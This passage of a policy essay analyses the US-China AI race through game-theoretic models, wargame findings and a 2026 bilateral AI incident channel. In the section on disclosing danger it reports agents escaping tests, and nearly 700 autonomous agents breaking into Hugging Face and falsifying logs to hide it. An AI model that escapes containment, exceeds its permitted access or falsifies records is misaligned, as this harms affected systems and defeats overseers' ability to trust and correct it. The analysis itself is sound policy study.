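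A state can also race and sabotage its rival at the same time. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first models the contest between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whether or not the other cooperates. The two economies would grow fastest if both cooperated, but both choose sabotage. Later versions of the model add powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of striking first, and each addition makes the competition worse.

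The result for repeated rounds is discouraging because repetition often makes cooperation easier. But a state can reward restraint in the next round only if it expects to survive the current one, and a weapon that might end the contest makes it less confident of that.

A state that is behind could concede the race without surrendering, accepting second place in AI if it keeps its independence and a share of the benefits. Delaney points out that even with a decisive advantage, the United States might decide that disempowering China was not worth doing. A confrontation would divert resources from American growth and end profitable trade, and the United States could lose cities if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived. Beijing therefore has some reason to hope that it would keep its independence if it conceded, but no guarantee.

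The leader might also be the one to concede. In Delaney's third step, the United States slows down because it would rather negotiate than fight. China would probably have to restrain its own programme in return, since a country that sabotaged American AI while building its own as fast as possible would invite retaliation. Delaney thinks such a deal would depend on verification, because each side would otherwise fear that the other had a secret project.

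Other researchers want to make losing the race less frightening. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to strengthen its AI systems and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, whoever leads the race. In the invented example, measures like these reduce the loss from 100 towards 40. At 40, a state would not attack even if it knew that its rival was about to win. A disclosure would then be much less dangerous, because a state that learned it was behind would have less to fear.

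However, the defences that make a country resilient to its rival's AI could also protect its own superintelligence project from sabotage. A rival that relied on MAIM might see them as preparation for a bid for dominance. Delaney notes that someone who wanted MAIM to work would even avoid the highest standard of computer security, so that rivals could keep watching and could stop a project without missiles.

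### What players do in games

Nobody has fought over a superintelligence, so researchers have asked people to act out the crisis. In the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, typically four teams represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and leading technology companies. The developers have drawn lessons from 43 games, each lasting four to five hours, run over four years.

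Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that technology firms usually end up racing each other, and that they often neglect safety internally while telling governments how much they care about it. It also reports that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI, and that the developers have become more worried about this over time. The facilitators found that disruptions to the chip supply created instability and slowed progress without stopping it.

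In MIRI's account of two tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. The essay's author had never seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in a game, but acknowledges that the sample is limited.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which participants were asked how the US government should respond to the development of AGI in a scenario called Two Moonshots. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it favoured a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its usual procedures.

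These results fit the idea that beliefs about timing and the value of winning drive the decision to attack, but they are weak evidence about how likely governments are to attack. Players know that nobody will die and that the game will end the same day. They don't answer to voters, generals or party rivals, and they may choose a missile strike partly because it makes the game more interesting. A government with months to deliberate might be more cautious, or it might be less cautious if an adviser's career depended on looking tough.

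The designers also influence the outcome. Intelligence Rising puts its players in conditions that resemble a race, so it is not surprising that they race. The finding that lagging governments "sometimes" attack comes from the impressions of the facilitators, who changed the players and perhaps the rules between sessions, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely Washington or Beijing would be to attack.

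War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests that such games are better used to study how and why players reach a decision, which they can explain in the discussion afterwards. If a team attacked, the organisers could ask whether it feared permanent defeat, misread its rival's progress, or thought it had only one turn left. To test disclosure, they could run the same scenario repeatedly, give half the lagging teams an accurate report of the leader's progress, leave the others to guess, and compare what the two groups did.

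## Whether the leader and the laggard have reason to sign

In reality, the leader has to agree to give the lagging team an accurate report, and will usually want something in return, whereas in a game the organisers can supply the report themselves.

### What a leader would give up

A leader might reveal its strength to persuade its rival that catching up is hopeless. That could work if the gap were several years, but a rival only two months behind would probably try harder, as the United States did after Sputnik. A very large gap is also dangerous, because a rival that fears for its independence may attack. A leader therefore has the best reason to disclose its strength when it is too far ahead to catch but not far enough ahead to overpower anyone, and no government can count on being in that position.

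A leader that stays quiet leaves its rival guessing. Weak states stay quiet to hide their weakness, but strong states also do so to avoid provoking an attack, so a silent state could be far ahead or far behind. Silence would be easier to interpret if every state wanted only to look strong and could prove how good its models were at any time. The strongest would then publish its proof, the next strongest would follow to avoid seeming weak, and eventually only the weakest would say nothing. Regular mandatory reports would remove the ambiguity, which some leaders may prefer to keep.

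One of Daley's conditions for reciprocal warning is that neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. He accepts that a leader that expected a durable lead would have no incentive to take part. A warning would give its rival time to respond and so weaken the leader's expected advantage.

Whether the leader should sign depends on how long it expects its lead to last, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of finishing first if it trains its next model in secret, and 70 per cent if it declares the run. Suppose also that reciprocal warning is worth 5 units to the leader, because it avoids surprises and emergency programmes. If finishing first is worth 20 units more than finishing second, the leader loses 2 units on average by declaring the run, which is less than the 5 it gains, so it should sign. If a durable lead makes finishing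 first worth 500 units more, it loses 50 on average and should refuse.

Any chance of winning that the leader loses goes to the laggard, so the laggard wants the agreement most when the leader wants it least. In this example, the laggard would gain 55 units from the second agreement and the leader would lose 45, so the laggard could in principle compensate the leader for signing, perhaps with trade concessions. But the leader could accept the concessions and then stop declaring its runs just before the one that mattered.

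Secrecy is also worth less if it is unlikely to last. If a rival would soon spot a training run in satellite images, the leader gives up little by declaring it. This argument gets weaker as more efficient algorithms make training runs easier to hide.

A leader might sign while the race was uncertain and withdraw once it expected its lead to last. The withdrawal would give the laggard some warning, but the laggard would not know what had changed or how long it had to respond, and might assume the worst.

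### What a laggard would gain

A laggard that has been bluffing successfully has the most to lose from verified disclosure. Khrushchev could not have agreed to American inspections of his missile sites in 1959 without revealing how few missiles he had.

China does not seem to be in that position. Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026 that the United States was leading and China was second, according to the Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Beijing would reveal little by confirming that it was behind, although the exact size of the gap would be new information.

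A laggard may have more reason to hide good results. DeepSeek's success led to calls for tighter controls on chip exports, so Beijing might expect to lose access to chips if it declared an impressive model. An editorial in the state-run China Daily (*中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险*, 2026) already accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China.

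A disclosure agreement gives the laggard early notice of what the leader is doing. The laggard makes declarations in return, but these are less useful to the leader because they describe weaker models. The leader therefore gets less from the exchange, unless it is unsure that it is ahead or the laggard offers something else as well.

In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think there would be discussions with China on AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He added that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world". This suggests a reason to talk that Daley's conditions leave out. A leader may share safety practices because it expects others to adopt them, and it gives up much less by doing so than by declaring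 its training runs.

### When acceleration is a prisoner's dilemma

Whether disclosure is useful to a state also depends on what it would do with the information. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from RAND, presents a simple model in which two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. They choose at the same time, and exactly one of them develops AGI.

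The first country to develop advanced AI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as war, misuse or loss of control.

Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline pace. A country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, but incurs the shared cost, so it gains

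(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*

If one country is already accelerating, both will incur *c* whether or not the other accelerates too. The other country's gain from accelerating is then (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is positive whenever being first is better than being second. So each country wants to accelerate if it expects the other to.

Now let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.25. A better chance of being first is then worth 0.25 × 80, or 20. The table gives the payoffs for two levels of shared cost.

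| What the countries choose | If the shared cost is 10 | If the shared cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 70 for that country, 30 for the other | 50 for that country, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both accelerate and each get 50, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*.

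When the cost is 30, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, because it gets 60 instead of the 50 it would get by accelerating. It is therefore stable for both countries to hold back. It is also stable for both to accelerate, because a country that holds back alone gets only 10. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game.

Information about the rival's choice is useful in the coordination game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States would accelerate whether it learned that China was holding back or accelerating. In the coordination game, it would match China's choice. With the numbers in the table, the United States should hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that China will. In general, the required confidence is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) divided by *c*, so it falls as the shared danger grows.

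The model has no leader or laggard, because the two countries start level. A small change gives an idea of what happens when one is ahead. *A*, *B* and *c* stay at 100, 20 and 10, but the leader has a 70 per cent chance of being first when both go at the same pace. By accelerating alone, the leader raises its chance to 80 per cent, which is worth 8. The laggard can raise its chance from 30 to 50 per cent in the same way, which is worth 16. The leader would therefore hold back if its rival did, but the laggard would not.

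These numbers are invented, but they suggest that leaders and laggards may want different agreements. A limit on development preserves the leader's advantage, so Chinese officials have good reason to treat American proposals for limits as a trap. A duty to give warning helps the laggard respond. A treaty that combined the two might offer each side something, though it would be harder to negotiate than either alone.

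Abraham and colleagues also point to evidence that the United States is more focused on building frontier models, and China on spreading AI through its economy. If so, China may see less difference between being first and second, and so would have less reason to accelerate.

### Restraint over several rounds

Countries can change their minds, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game continue for many rounds. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability *p*. If it does not, both countries collect a return on their progress and choose again. Each gets *C* if both held back and *D* if both accelerated, while a country that accelerated alone gets *F*.

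Under what they call a grim trigger strategy, both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Rearranging their condition, restraint lasts if

*c* + (*C* − *D*) × *p*/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*)

The left side is a country's loss from setting off permanent acceleration. The right side is its gain before the other country reacts, which comes from a better chance of getting AGI in that round and a higher return if AGI does not arrive.

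This example uses the prisoner's dilemma from the table, where *c* is 10, and sets *C* to 4, *D* to 2 and *F* to 5. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 28 and the right side is 4.7, so both countries hold back. At 80 per cent, the left side is 10.5 and the right side is 16.6, so restraint fails. Restraint starts to fail at about 52 per cent.

Restraint depends on the threat of retaliation. If each country had to choose a pace at the start and keep to it, accelerating would be the better choice under the same numbers, at any value of *p*.

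Abraham and colleagues think repeated play makes verification more important, because a country cannot retaliate against something it has not noticed. A round in the model can be read as the time it takes to detect acceleration. If detection takes a month instead of a year, AGI is much less likely to arrive before the other side can react, so there is less to gain from cheating. Advance declarations of large training runs could speed up detection even without a formal limit on their size.

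The chance of AGI arriving is the same in every round of the model, but in reality it would probably rise as AI improved. That could make restraint fail earlier than the 52 per cent figure implies. If both countries knew that restraint would collapse in 2029, neither could threaten to end it as punishment for cheating in 2028, so it would collapse in 2028 as well, and by the same reasoning in 2027. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive may be one of the few things that reduce this problem.

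### Why both sides must know about the danger

Everyone in the model agrees about the risks. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real countries may not, and the table shows why that matters. Suppose the United States thinks the shared cost is 30, while China thinks it is 10. China will accelerate whatever the United States does. If American officials realise this, they will accelerate too, even though they would prefer mutual restraint.

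American evidence about the danger might persuade China that the true cost was 30. But if the United States did not know that China had changed its mind, it would still expect China to accelerate. Each government has to know about the danger, know that the other knows, and know that the other is aware of this. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Abraham and colleagues think cooperation needs it, along with a way to verify that each side is keeping its commitments.

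A joint review of a serious accident could help create such common knowledge, because officials from both countries would see the same evidence and watch each other react. Published research is a weaker substitute. Both governments can read it, but neither can tell whether the other believes it.

Each side has reason to distrust the other's warnings, because a laggard might exaggerate the danger to get the leader to slow down, and a leader might do the same to discourage its rival. Evidence that the other side can check, such as the records of an incident, should be more convincing than warnings in a speech.

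### Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma

Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the danger is large enough to make restraint stable. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it is, at least for superintelligence. They call the race a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if the other also holds back but would rather race than hold back alone. This has the same structure as the RAND coordination game.

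One argument against racing starts from the two assumptions behind the usual case for it: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this. According to this argument, if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous for three reasons. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower the rest of their own country, which would probably end democracy in the United States.

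Katzke and Futerman think a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, do not know about the project, or believe they can still win. An honest declaration from a leader that was far ahead could remove all three protections.

In a trust dilemma, verification does not have to be perfect. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a table in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The table seems to swap the other two payoffs, because as it stands a state would do better to hold back whatever its rival did. Swapping them back gives 2 to a state that races alone and 0 to its restrained rival, which matches their description. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too.

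That is a very low bar, but another of their examples sets a much higher one. In it, the United States believes there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence if it built one. If it does not build one, it believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds one. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build one. Both examples support the same conclusion, but the second would require far better verification.

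The argument's main weakness is that a decisive military advantage makes winning more valuable and the race more dangerous. In the RAND model, such an advantage raises both *A* − *B* and *c*, and the race is a trust dilemma only if the danger grows enough to outweigh the prize. Katzke and Futerman reach their conclusion partly by assuming that states care mainly about their own survival. A government that wanted to dominate its rivals, or whose leaders expected to be the few people in control, might see the same facts and choose to race.

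Their proposal also goes further than reciprocal warning, because states would agree not to pursue superintelligence at all. Still, a leader that accepted their view of the dangers would have less reason to hide its project to protect a lead, because it would not want to win with that project.

### Disclosing danger instead of strength

In terms of the RAND model, news about a rival's strength mostly changes beliefs about who will be first and how much being first is worth, while news about danger changes beliefs about the shared harm. A state could therefore want its rival to know about the dangers but not about its own position.

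The case for warning a rival becomes stronger when an accident crosses a border. In a hypothetical case, an American AI agent escapes from a test and disrupts hospitals in China. If Washington says nothing, there is a 20 per cent chance that Beijing will take this for an attack and retaliate. A prompt warning reduces the chance to 2 per cent, but it also reveals something about the agent, which is a loss of 4 units to the United States. If retaliation would do the United States 10 units of harm, the warning reduces that harm by only 1.8 units on average, so Washington does better to stay silent. If retaliation would do 100 units of harm, the average reduction is 18, and Washington does better to give the warning.

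More serious incidents therefore give both sides a reason to share warnings, but this may not hold if the secrets also become more valuable. If the warning about a very advanced agent revealed information worth 20 units, staying silent would again be better, even though retaliation would mean a loss of 100 units.

Information about an AI system's dangers can be hard to separate from information about its strengths. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. A government that received a full account would learn about a danger, but also that an American company's agents could coordinate a large attack. A useful warning could leave out most of that account. The receiving government needs to know which systems are at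 risk, how to block the intrusion and whether anyone ordered it, but not how the model was designed or trained.

Whether anyone ordered a cyberattack is the hardest question to answer convincingly. A state that had launched one deliberately could report it as an accident to avoid retaliation. If a government made that claim often, other states would soon give little weight to its real warnings.

Some other safety topics carry less risk. Bucknall and colleagues examined which technical safety work rivals could share and concluded that verification methods and common protocols may be suitable. A protocol might set out how long to test a model before release, or what to do when an agent gets out of a test environment. It can be useful without revealing how any particular model performed. Verification research is also attractive to share because both sides need to trust the tools before either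 will let the other use them.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are much more sensitive, but two governments could agree that they should take place without sharing the questions or scores.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started with the dangers of AI. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council published its own account the next day.

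The American and Chinese texts, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The Chinese text refers to artificial intelligence and says the next exchange will take place "in" November, while the American text says "by" November. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

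Neither quoted passage requires a government to declare its chips, its training runs or what its models can do. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November, which the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, and that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives a similar account and adds his warning that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. At the same event, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation to be the main theme of the relationship, as the Chinese news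 site ifeng reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent made the more specific claim that the leaders agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

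The next round of the AI dialogue was a separate event, which both sides had confirmed for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). The newspaper also reported that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had led the first round in September. A Caixin essay of 24 November described the November round as upcoming, so it is unclear whether the meeting took place and what, if anything, it produced.

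Much of the incident channel also remains undefined. Suppose an agent built by an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. The company would have to notice and tell Washington. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. American officials would then have to decide whether the break-in was serious enough to report to Beijing, and the two governments have not published a threshold.

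Experts differ on where the threshold for a warning should be. Triolo thinks an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country is a likely trigger, which could cover minor break-ins. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would produce more warnings and more chances to practise, but it would reveal more about each side's agents.

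Someone also has to answer the call and understand it. Triolo suggests technical staff could work through existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Neither government has said publicly who would do this work.

The two governments may next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, as Gilad Abiri proposes in the Caixin essay (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). That would fit with Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices. Such a discussion might be difficult for an American administration that opposes international regulation of AI, though a government can compare rules with a rival without adopting the same ones.

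The arrangement fits the idea that rivals will share warnings about danger before information about their strength. Trump said on 20 November that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but he also described AI as a contest to be won. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told the Global Times that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne.

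A less flattering explanation is that an incident channel was the easiest thing to announce at a summit. It required no concession from either government at the time. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Better evidence would come from how the governments behave when a warning is embarrassing, for example if Beijing had to admit that a Chinese agent had broken into an American bank.

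Even a channel that worked perfectly would fall well short of the reciprocal warning Daley describes, because it would carry news only after something had gone wrong.
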